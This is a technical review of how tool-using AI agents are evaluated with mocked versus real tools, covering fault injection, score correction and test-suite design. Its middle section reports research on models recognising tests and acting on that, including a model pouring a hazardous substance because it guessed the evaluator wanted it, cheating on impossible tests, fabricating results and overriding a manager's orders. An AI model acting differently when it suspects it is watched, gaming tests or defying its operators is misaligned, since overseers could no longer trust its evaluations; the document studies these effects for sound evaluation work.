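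In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach and rejected tool calls at random. Their agents fill gaps in a timetable or a similar grid, using tools that look up answers in static files. They tested rejection rates of 0%, 10% and 30% with one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on one subject, course scheduling. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps or many misleading options. They present the results as heatmaps without an overall figure for the loss.

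The model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark. If each step was a tool call, a 10% rejection rate would mean about 16 rejections per task, and a 30% rate about 47. The test therefore measures persistence through frequent visible errors and can't show whether an agent would notice a truncated table.

### Choosing faults and rates from production logs

The best guide to realistic faults is a record of what the agent's tools have returned in real use. An evaluator can turn such logs into a test in five steps:

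1. Collect the tool results that agents received, with the tool's name and the time of each call.
2. Count each kind of visible error and divide by the total number of calls to that tool.
3. Take a random sample of replies that looked successful and compare them with the original data, because an error log won't contain these faults.
4. Measure how long each fault lasts. An agent can wait for a database lock to clear, but waiting won't renew an expired password.
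5. Inject the faults at the measured rates, with the same random seeds for every agent in the comparison.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) illustrates the second step, although its data comes from a benchmark. It reports different types of errors as shares of all the tool calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 made on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. Successful and failed tasks had similar error rates, which suggests that the agent usually recovered from visible errors and failed for other reasons.

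The evaluator should inject a fault at the point where the logs recorded it. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), LangChain and other agent frameworks can retry failed calls themselves. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing and the framework makes up to three retries, all four attempts fail only once in 10,000 calls. An evaluator who measured the 10% at the server but injected errors at that rate after the retries would give the agent 1,000 times as many errors as it should see.

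It also matters whether a rate applies to a call or to a whole task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its rates to each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to have a fault. With a rate *p* per call and *n* calls, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 34% for the four calls of the renaming task and 88% for a task with 20 calls. Rare faults, however, may not appear in a test. If a tool truncates one reply in 1,000, a test with 500 calls has a 61% chance of containing no truncated replies. The evaluator can run extra tests in which the fault always occurs and give them a small weight in the overall score.

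Developers without their own logs might use public bug reports. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public tool projects. Among the failures they used, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed replies, and 9.7% were delays or missing replies. Permanent faults made up 91.3%. When they injected this mixture, the average task-completion score of two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

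Iannillo and colleagues warn that these are shares of reported failures, not rates at which tools fail in operation. People are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back than a timeout that clears by itself. They may not notice a reply that contains a plausible wrong value, so the real share of such replies could be higher. The researchers also chose some settings by hand, such as a 30-second delay, so the fall in scores shows how these agents perform under heavy stress and can't be used to predict how much quality they would lose in normal use.

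The mix of failures also depends on the source. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures reported on GitHub with those described in research papers. The share of failures in carrying out actions was 48 percentage points higher in the GitHub reports.

### What an invented mixture does to the score

An evaluator who makes up the fault rates also determines part of the result. If *w* is the share of runs with a particular fault *f*, and *S* is the score on those runs, the overall score is

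S = Σ w_f S_f.

RetryRealistic's agents gave false answers in 6.1% of runs with a locked database and 38.3% of runs with truncated data. A test with 80% locked databases and 20% truncated data would give an overall rate of 12.5%. Reversing the proportions would raise the rate to 31.9% without any change in the agents' behavior.

The mixture of scenarios can change which agent scores higher. GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 of AgentCheck's 120 scenarios and Llama passed 77. But on the ten scenarios with contradictory data, Llama passed seven and GPT-4.1 mini passed three. Ten scenarios are too few to establish a difference between the models, but a benchmark with mostly contradictory data could have ranked Llama first.

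The score also depends on how long a fault lasts. In RetryRealistic, a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, so an agent that retries up to three times gets past it 87.5% of the time. If the chance were 10%, the same agent would get past it only 27% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the real rates can still publish a separate score for each fault and state how long it lasted, so that developers can apply the rates from their own logs.

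## Do models behave differently when tool results look fake?

Sometimes they do. In experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's belief that it is being tested changes how often it misbehaves, but the size and even the direction of the change differ between models. Studies of simulated environments haven't established how much of this effect comes from the tool results, because they also change the prompts or the task.

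Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. They separately measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it mentions during a run that the task may be a test, and whether this recognition changes its actions. A model might identify every test and still act as it would in real use.

### Cues in mocked results

An agent learns about its surroundings mostly through tool results, so a careless mock can reveal that it is being tested even if the user's request is realistic. The table shows how this could happen to the file agent.

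| Cue | How a mock can produce it | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | A script fills the folder with notes by "Test User". | Use varied, plausible names. |
| Empty directory | The folder of a supposedly busy project holds only draft.txt. | Add older files that the task doesn't need. |
| Implausibly tidy data | Every note has the same layout and no typing errors. | Imitate the irregularities of real notes. |
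| Identical timestamps | The set-up script creates all the files in the same second. | Give the files different dates. |
| Contradictions between calls | `read_file` returns the old text after a successful write. | Use a stateful fake or real files. |

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated plant in which agents look after a crew. In early experiments, agents inferred that the plant was a simulation because the crew had placeholder names, the equipment readings were all zero on the first shift, sensor timestamps counted up from zero, and two readings taken during one shift had the same time. The developers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before each test, switched to calendar dates, and made the clock advance slightly with every tool call.

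In the 672 runs analysed after these corrections, only three of the agents' reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and in those three the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation. In one, the agent refused a malicious request partly because the plant's readings were physically consistent. The developers give no count for the early runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An agent may also suspect a simulation without mentioning it in its report.

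### Recognising a test when asked

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models after the fact whether a transcript came from a test. Williams and colleagues used a similar question in their work on simulated deployment at OpenAI. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones that reuse the beginnings of real conversations, and traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2 was the tested model throughout, and they took three measurements:

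- **Detection.** A separate GPT-5.2 call received the whole transcript and classified it as real use or an evaluation.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitoring model checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
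|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of skill | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector recognised almost every traditional test, but the simulated conversations were about as hard to identify as real ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`, which come from the task rather than from tool results. The comparison also excluded coding sessions, so it doesn't show whether the simulated coding tools described earlier would raise suspicion.

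In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the tools. They built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program, in which an *auditor* model plays the user and writes the tool results for the model under test. The original Petri sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team gave the tested model a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

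One test compared real sessions of ordinary tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code with sessions in which the auditor simulated the environment for the same tasks. Most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated session from a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so differences in style may have affected the results.

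When Souly and colleagues used the same set-up to test whether models would sabotage safety research, the models again identified most of the test sessions as tests. The researchers call this *task-driven* awareness, as opposed to the *environment-driven* awareness that implausible tool results cause. A better mock can reduce only environment-driven awareness.

### Suspicion stated during a run

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew attention to the problem in October 2025. It showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios (Fortune, 2025). In Souly and colleagues' evaluations, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's testing and safety, Anthropic reports that stated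 awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models.

Models don't always remark on an artificial setting. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks where the model replied only once and 6% of those where it received feedback as it acted. These figures cover only runs with visible reasoning, and most of the cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely commented on the simulation itself, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

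A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound. The gap can be very large. In OpenAI's skill tests, the detector recognised nearly every transcript, while the monitor found no stated awareness of an alignment evaluation.

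*Trilemma* (2026), a study of simulated workplaces, separates agents' comments about how the environment works from their comments about what the evaluator wants. An agent that notices a simulated clock may not have thought about the test's purpose.

Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests. It also found that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both mentioned a test in roughly 1% of their replies to harmful requests from real users. A model's behaviour in a test may still be representative if the model is equally suspicious of the same request in real use.

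### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from experiments that alter models' awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two from 2025. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models towards or away from test awareness, which shifted their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about evaluations in models' chains of thought, which changed the rate of covert actions. Neither experiment shows that a placeholder name in a tool result would have the same effect.

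In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's runs were unsafe 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because the more blatantly dangerous tasks may have caused both suspicion and refusals. Overall, *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion. In one run, a model considered that refusing a hazardous pour might be the right answer, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. Suspicion can therefore make an agent less careful if it guesses that the evaluator wants the task completed.

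Anthropic found only modest behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had been less confident about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the system card quoted by Willison (2025), it withheld the full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model had often said it was in a test and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to reflect what it would do in real use.

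### Making Petri's simulations more realistic

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so unrealistic tool results could affect many of its safety findings. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. It also edited the scenario instructions, for example by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the edited instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

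Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this may not mean they behaved better, because some models missed the opportunities for misconduct that the developers had hidden among ordinary material.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They measured the effect by the *realism win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge model mistakes the audit for the real session. As with OpenAI's discriminator, 50% would mean the judge was guessing. In five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

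The judge flagged the environment as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the more complicated environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of. A stateful fake or a real copy of the codebase would avoid this problem.

The 32.8% figure may overstate the realism. Menon found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair, and that win rates suggest more realism than the same judge's ratings of single transcripts. For Sonnet 4.5, the judge that Kissane and colleagues used, the difference was 28 to 45 percentage points. The increase from 4.6% is more informative than the 32.8% itself, since the same judge scored both versions.

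Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation for each of the auditor's actions. In a method they call *critique refinement*:

1. The auditor drafts several versions of its next action, such as a tool result.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the drafts.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the versions in pairs, and the audit continues with the winner.

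On 149 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate rose from 10% to 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 14% to 23%. The rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed low, rising from 2% to 7% and from 1% to 6%. A second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real harness such as Claude Code. It raised Sonnet 4.6's rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% but didn't reduce stated awareness.

### Holding the task fixed

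To separate the effect of a realistic environment from that of a realistic task, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had Petri recreate the rest. The agent then worked without further user input, so the auditor mainly supplied the tool results. A lighter version of critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points. But for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither critique refinement nor DISH alone reached a 20% win rate. These models could still identify most of the simulations, even though the tasks were real and harmless.

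That experiment measured only recognition. The closest evidence on behavior comes from Kissane and colleagues, who used the same five cheating scenarios with and without real materials. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the error margins were wide. The realistic version also changed the system prompt and tool descriptions, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the tool results.

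In Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment, critique refinement increased the score for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reduced it in GPT-5.5. But the refined audits were also longer, less direct and more gradual. In one original scenario, GPT-5.5 ran a power station's monitoring system and alerted the regulator against a manager's orders. In the refined version, nobody gave those orders, so the model didn't have the same reason to act.

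Petri's scoring rules are also a problem because its judge can give at most 4 out of 10 for anything an agent does after stating that its actions aren't real. If a more realistic audit prevents that statement, the same action can score higher.

None of these studies changes only the tool results and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A stateful fake would make such an experiment fairly easy, because an evaluator could keep the prompt, tools and task the same and load the fake with either placeholder or realistic data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 24% and 39%, the evaluator would need about 150 runs with each version, and many more if the misbehaviour were rarer.

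### Tests of skill and tests of conduct

Suspicion should usually matter less in tests of skill, which measure whether an agent can do something, such as rename a file without losing its contents. A model that recognises a fake folder still has to know how to use `write_file`. OpenAI's detector identified every SWE-bench transcript as a test, but that alone is no reason to think GPT-5.2 would be worse at repairing software in real use.

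Recognition could still affect the score if the agent takes fewer precautions with unimportant files, deliberately does badly or writes code to suit the grader. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 29.06% of its SWE-bench runs. It is reasonable to expect a small effect, but none of the studies above measured how recognition changes skill scores. A contradictory result can also lower the score without making the agent suspicious, as happened to agent B when the mock kept returning the old notes.

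A test of conduct measures what an agent chooses to do, such as whether it emails a customer's password to a stranger. If the stranger is called "Test User", the agent may refuse because it thinks the evaluator wants a refusal, or send the password because it thinks no real person can be harmed. Neither result would show how it treats real customers. Before relying on such a test, an evaluator should read some transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test, fix any cues that come from the mock, and run the test again.

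## How well do scores on mocked tools predict scores on real ones?

The accuracy of mocked scores as predictors of real ones varies too much with the mock and the model to give a general figure. In the few direct comparisons, mocked scores ranged from almost the same as real ones to 38 points higher. An evaluator can measure the gap for a particular test by running a random sample of its tasks with both mocked and real tools, then use the result to correct the mocked score.

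*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses only real tool servers, states that mock implementations limit how well other benchmarks predict real-world performance. Few researchers have checked this by running the same tasks on both mocked and real tools.

### Live websites and stored pages

*UniACE* ran two sets of research tasks in the same harness, once on the live web and once on stored copies of web pages. All four models scored higher on the stored pages.

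| Tasks | Model | Live web | Stored pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | +34.5 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | +37.7 |

On the live web, some pages had disappeared and others blocked automated visitors. Some tools returned so much advertising and standard page text that it used up the model's token budget. Qwen took in about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web, compared with 17,000 on the stored pages.

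The stored pages also changed the tasks. The developers downloaded the reference sources that the benchmarks supply and checked the copies by hand, so the agents worked with a cleaner and probably much smaller collection than the live web. *UniACE* therefore warns against attributing the score differences to the web's instability.

The better model stayed ahead in both pairs, but the size of its lead changed. Gemini led Qwen by 46.5 points on the live web and 19.5 on stored pages, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35. An evaluator also can't measure the gap between mocked and real scores for one model and apply it to another. Qwen scored 34.5 points lower on the live web than on stored pages. Subtracting the same amount from Gemini's stored-page score would predict 44% on the live web, but Gemini scored 71%.

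*GroupTravelBench* (2026) found almost no gap between scores on mocked and real tools. Its agents plan trips for groups of travellers who want different things. The mock stores more than 250,000 real replies from travel services, and a language model writes a reply based on similar records when the exact call isn't stored. Four models planned trips with both the mock and the live services. Scores for how well the plans suited the group ranged from roughly 7 to 10.5, and each model's score differed by at most 0.07 between the mock and the live services. Each model's average on four other measures, scored out of 100, differed by at most 0.55 points.

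The stored replies answered only 38 to 67% of the mocked calls, and the language model answered the rest. Mocked and live scores probably matched closely partly because the model's examples came from the same services that the live runs used. *UniACE* replaced a messy source with a tidy one.

The choice of measures probably helped too. One of the four counts how many of the travellers' preferences the agent discovers, which depends more on the conversation than on the tools. Another, the share of plans that pass every feasibility check, was 8% or lower for all four models, so inaccurate tool results could not have lowered it much.

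### An average can hide opposite changes

*EXP-002*, a post on a personal blog, describes a much smaller comparison. The author tested a home media server agent on 14 requests, such as finding a film from a vague description. The agent averaged 3.57 out of 5 with mocked tools and 3.77 over three runs with real ones. The post concludes that mocked scores are a trustworthy lower bound on real ones.

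Fourteen tasks from one agent can't support that conclusion, and the post's own figures are evidence against it. Its detailed table lists only eight of the tasks, whose average score rose from 2.69 on mocks to 4.09 on real tools. If the overall scores are plain averages of all 14, the average for the other six must have fallen from about 4.7 to 3.3. The mock scores were therefore too low on some tasks and too high on others, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

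### Invented results in 320 paired runs

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether simulated tools change how often agents invent results. Four OpenAI models each performed the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The real tools included web search, a sandboxed Python interpreter, a calculator and restricted file access. A run counted as fabricated if the agent answered confidently without any successful tool call.

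An ordinary significance test can't show that two conditions are alike, because a small study may simply fail to detect a difference. Gurram used an *equivalence test*, which works like this:

1. Before the analysis, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be acceptable, here 10 percentage points in either direction.
2. One test asks whether the data rule out a real-tool rate at least 10 points lower than the simulated one.
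3. Another asks whether they rule out a rate at least 10 points higher.
4. The conditions count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10.

| Model | Fabricated, simulated tools | Fabricated, real tools | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent? |
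|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 11.2% | −4.6 to 7.3 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.5% | 13.8% | −5.8 to 8.4 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 6.2% | −7.7 to 2.1 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 15.0% | −15.7 to −2.1 | no |
| All four | 13.8% | 11.6% | −5.3 to 0.6 | yes |

A margin of 10 points is wide for something that happens in about 14% of runs, since any real rate between roughly 4% and 24% would fall inside it. The interval for all four models combined is much narrower than the margin, so the result is stronger than equivalence requires. For GPT-4.1, the fabrication rate may have been more than 10 points higher with simulated tools than with real ones.

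In 33 of the 320 pairs, the agent fabricated in one run but not the other. In 23 of these, before any tool had run, the agent had chosen to call a tool in one run but not the other, so the tool results can't have caused the difference. Gurram attributes it to ordinary variation between runs.

The pilot doesn't show that simulated tools predict task success. A fabricated run contains no successful tool call, so the accuracy of the tool results hardly affects the fabrication rate. Two versions of a tool could produce the same rate even if agents solved twice as many tasks with one as with the other.

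### The same runs under two graders

In Gurram's main study, the choice of grader changed scores more than the switch to live tools did in any of the comparisons above. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the tasks instead of giving the answers.

The original grader passed an answer if the start of the reference appeared near the beginning of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the reference's first few longer words. An answer that mentioned Mumbai would pass whatever temperature it gave.

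Gurram replaced this with a program that passes a run only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent called the required tools.
- The calls ran with the right arguments.
- Any changes to stored data were the ones the user had asked for.
- The values in the final answer came from the correct tool results.

The table compares the two graders on exactly the same runs.

| Model | Text matching | Calls, state and values |
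|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.6% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 5.6% |

The seven models form 21 pairs, and the graders agreed on the better model in only 12 of them. The score for o3-mini comes from 35 runs, compared with 306 for each of the others.

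The stricter grader is open to question because Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data. It disagreed with the majority vote of three human annotators on 18 runs. Gurram checked these runs against the correct tool results and found that the grader was right in 16 and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators had worked from the same uninformative references that the text matcher used.

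This grader could recompute the correct result after the run because the mocked weather tool always returns the same values for the same arguments. With a live weather service, the evaluator would have to save each result at the time of the call.

### Why Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.6%

Gemini's low score came largely from a rule in the harness. Its prompt asked models to write tool calls as ordinary text, and many runs went like this:

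1. The model wrote a request for a tool call.
2. Nothing made it stop there, so it continued and wrote a final answer containing the result it expected.
3. The harness looked for a final answer first, found one and ended the run.
4. The tool never ran.

Gemini executed no tool in 94% of its runs. The text matcher often passed these runs anyway because the invented answers mentioned the right city or event.

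Real tools wouldn't have helped, because the harness would still have ended the run before calling them. The interface had a large effect, though. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when the harness gave it the tools' argument schemas, which the original prompt had left out.

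*UniACE* also found large harness effects. Llama's reported score on the research tasks was 80.8% in the benchmark's own harness but 26.3% in *UniACE*'s, both with live web access. That 54.5-point difference is nearly eight times the seven-point difference between live and stored pages.

A poor grader can also hide the effect of a fault. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. Under the strict grader, this raised the error rate by 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, across 1,085 pairs of runs. When a panel of three language models graded the same runs, the error rate rose by 2.5 points. Under the text matcher, it fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference. An evaluator should therefore check the grader and the harness before blaming a mock for a misleading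 score.

### Correcting a mocked score

Robotics researchers have a similar problem, because a simulated robot is cheap to test and a real one is slow. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones through a method called *prediction-powered inference*. It works for agents and mocked tools as follows:

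1. Draw a large set of *N* tasks and a smaller set of *n* further tasks at random from the same collection.
2. Run the *N* tasks on mocks only.
3. Run each of the *n* tasks twice, once on mocks and once on real tools.
4. Add the average difference in the paired runs to the average mocked score.

If each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

estimate = mean of mock on *N* + mean of (real − mock) on *n*.

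The second term corrects the mock's bias. If the mock passes too many tasks, this term is negative and lowers the estimate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same method to robots, points out that the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. A poor simulator only makes it less precise. The standard error, which measures this precision, is the square root of

var(mock)/*N* + var(real − mock)/*n*.

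Running more mocked tasks reduces only the first part. The second part depends on the number of paired tasks and on how often the mock and the real tool lead to different outcomes.

The next table shows three invented cases. In each, the agent using mocks passes 82% of 500 tasks and 49 of 60 paired tasks.

| Outcome of the 60 paired tasks | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on both | 39 | 47 | 39 |
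| Pass only on mocks | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Pass only on real tools | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Fail on both | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Estimate of real success | 68.7% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Standard error of the estimate | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Standard error from the 60 real runs alone | 6.0 points | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

In case A, the real runs passed eight fewer tasks than the mocked runs. The correction is −8/60, or −13.3 points, and reduces 82% to 68.7%. For the standard error, the average squared difference is 12/60 because the runs disagreed on 12 tasks. Therefore

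var(real − mock) = 12/60 − (8/60)² = 0.182

var(mock) = 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148

standard error = √(0.148/500 + 0.182/60) = 0.058.

The 60 real runs alone would have given an estimate of 68.3% with a standard error of 6.0 points. Adding the 500 mocked runs improved the precision only about as much as running five more tasks on real tools would have. In case B, where the mock was wrong on only two tasks, the mocked runs make the estimate as precise as about 200 real runs would.

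In Case C, the agent passed 49 tasks on mocks and 49 on real tools, but the results differed on 20 tasks. Although the averages match, combining the mock and real results gives a less precise estimate than using the real results alone. A mock adds precision only if its results tend to match the real tool's on each task. Neither *UniACE*'s table nor *GroupTravelBench*'s averages can show whether they do.

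Badithela and colleagues' method reduced the number of real robot trials they needed by 20 to 25%, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. One version of the method guards against this by also using the confidence interval from the real trials alone. For agents, the reduction could be larger or smaller, depending on the mock.

The simple standard error is also unreliable when there are few disagreements. In case B, another 60 tasks might have produced four or five disagreements instead of two. Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals that stay valid in small samples.

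### Choosing and running the paired tasks

The evaluator has to choose the paired tasks at random. If the paired tasks include only those that are cheap or harmless to run on real tools, the correction won't apply to the rest. The evaluator should exclude tasks that can't be run on real tools, such as transferring money without a test account, from the estimate and report their mocked score separately.

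The model, prompt, harness, grader, time limit and starting data should be the same in the mocked and real runs, so that only the tools differ. If the mocked calendar is empty and the real test account has 40 events, the comparison measures the effect of the different data as well as the quality of the mock.

Even with a perfect mock, two runs of the same task can end differently. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs faster, ran eight agents three times on every task. An agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but its results on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task with either mocked or real tools, two independent runs, one with each, will have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

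The 12 disagreements in case A could therefore come partly from random variation in the agent's behavior. Their direction is more informative, because random variation would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 only about 4% of the time. The evaluator can separate the agent's variation from the mock's effect by running the paired tasks twice on the mock and counting how often the two runs disagree. Averaging several runs of each task, on both mocks and real tools, reduces the variation and makes the correction more precise.

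The evaluator has to repeat the paired runs for each model and after any substantial change to the agent. For example, an improved agent may start to check its work and encounter faults in the mock that the old version never reached.

The same question applies to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds, so an evaluation that simulates both the user and the tools needs real people in its paired runs. Otherwise, its estimate applies only to simulated users.

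### A layered test suite

Developers can't run every task on real tools after every change, but they can run different tests at different times. *Eval Passed, With All Tools Mocked* places recorded replay between fixed-reply tests and scheduled live scenarios. The replay runs each time developers merge a change into the main branch. The version below adds injected faults and the paired runs.

| When | Tests | Tools |
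|---|---|---|
| Every proposed change | choice of tool, arguments, refusals and short editing tasks | fixed replies, small stateful fakes, temporary directories |
| Every change to the main version | longer tasks with known routes | recorded replay |
| Every night | complete tasks, several runs each, with and without injected faults | real tools in a sandbox, with fakes for outside services |
| Before a release, and monthly | a random sample of tasks on both mocks and real tools | the usual mocks, and real services with test accounts |

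Tests that run on every change should finish within minutes and rarely fail without a reason, or developers will ignore them. Nightly tests can take hours, so they can include slow tools and enough repetitions to detect a small decline in scores. Running a sample of tasks with both mocked and real tools shows how far to trust the mocked scores until the next release.

A failure in only one layer helps locate the problem. If the fixed-reply tests pass and the recorded ones fail, the agent has probably started to make different calls. *Eval Passed, With All Tools Mocked* suggests instead that an outside service has changed its format, but a recording keeps returning the old format until somebody replaces it, so tests would pass on the recordings and fail on the real tool.

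The article also recommends failing a run whenever its calls differ from the recording. Such a failure is a useful warning, but the new calls may be just as good as the recorded ones. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) also replays recorded results, but it scores a run by its effects, whichever calls the agent made. A developer can do the same and review the unrecorded calls separately.

### When to refresh the recordings

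Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 tool servers, an average of 18 each. Not every new version changes a tool's replies, but recordings for a frequently updated server can become outdated within months.

A developer can check for this every night by sending a sample of the recorded read-only calls to the real service and comparing the replies. Three events should prompt a new recording:

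- The service publishes a new version or changes a tool's schema.
- The nightly comparison finds a changed field, type or error message.
- Agents make more calls that have no recorded result.

The same agent can score differently on old and new recordings, so after a refresh the developer should run the previous version of the agent on the new recordings before comparing it with the current version. Keeping the old recordings lets the developer reproduce earlier scores.

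### What a published score should disclose

Readers need to know whether real or simulated tools answered the agent's calls. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of how agents select tools, states that its calls went to StableToolBench's simulated service rather than live ones, and that it allowed only calls that read data. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) uses mock servers and states that its measurements therefore describe the agent's side of the work, not the delays or energy use of real connected devices.

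Mocked tools described as "deterministic" can still give different replies from run to run. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) describes its 22 map tools as deterministic mocks that return the same results in every run. The tools search stored replies for an exact match, then for a similar one. If neither exists, GPT-5.3 writes the reply at temperature 1.0, which allows its wording and content to vary. Readers therefore need to know how many calls reached this last stage. *GroupTravelBench*, for example, publishes the share of calls that its stored replies answered.

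UiPath's agent software keeps a simulation tag in the records of simulated runs, according to the company's guide *Configuring simulations for agent tools*. The software allows real and simulated runs in the same evaluation set, so developers should report their scores separately, which the tag makes easy.

A published score should come with at least this information:

- the kind of substitute for each tool, and the date of any recordings
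- the rule for calls without a stored result, and how often it applied
- any known differences from the real tool, such as changes that the mock doesn't save
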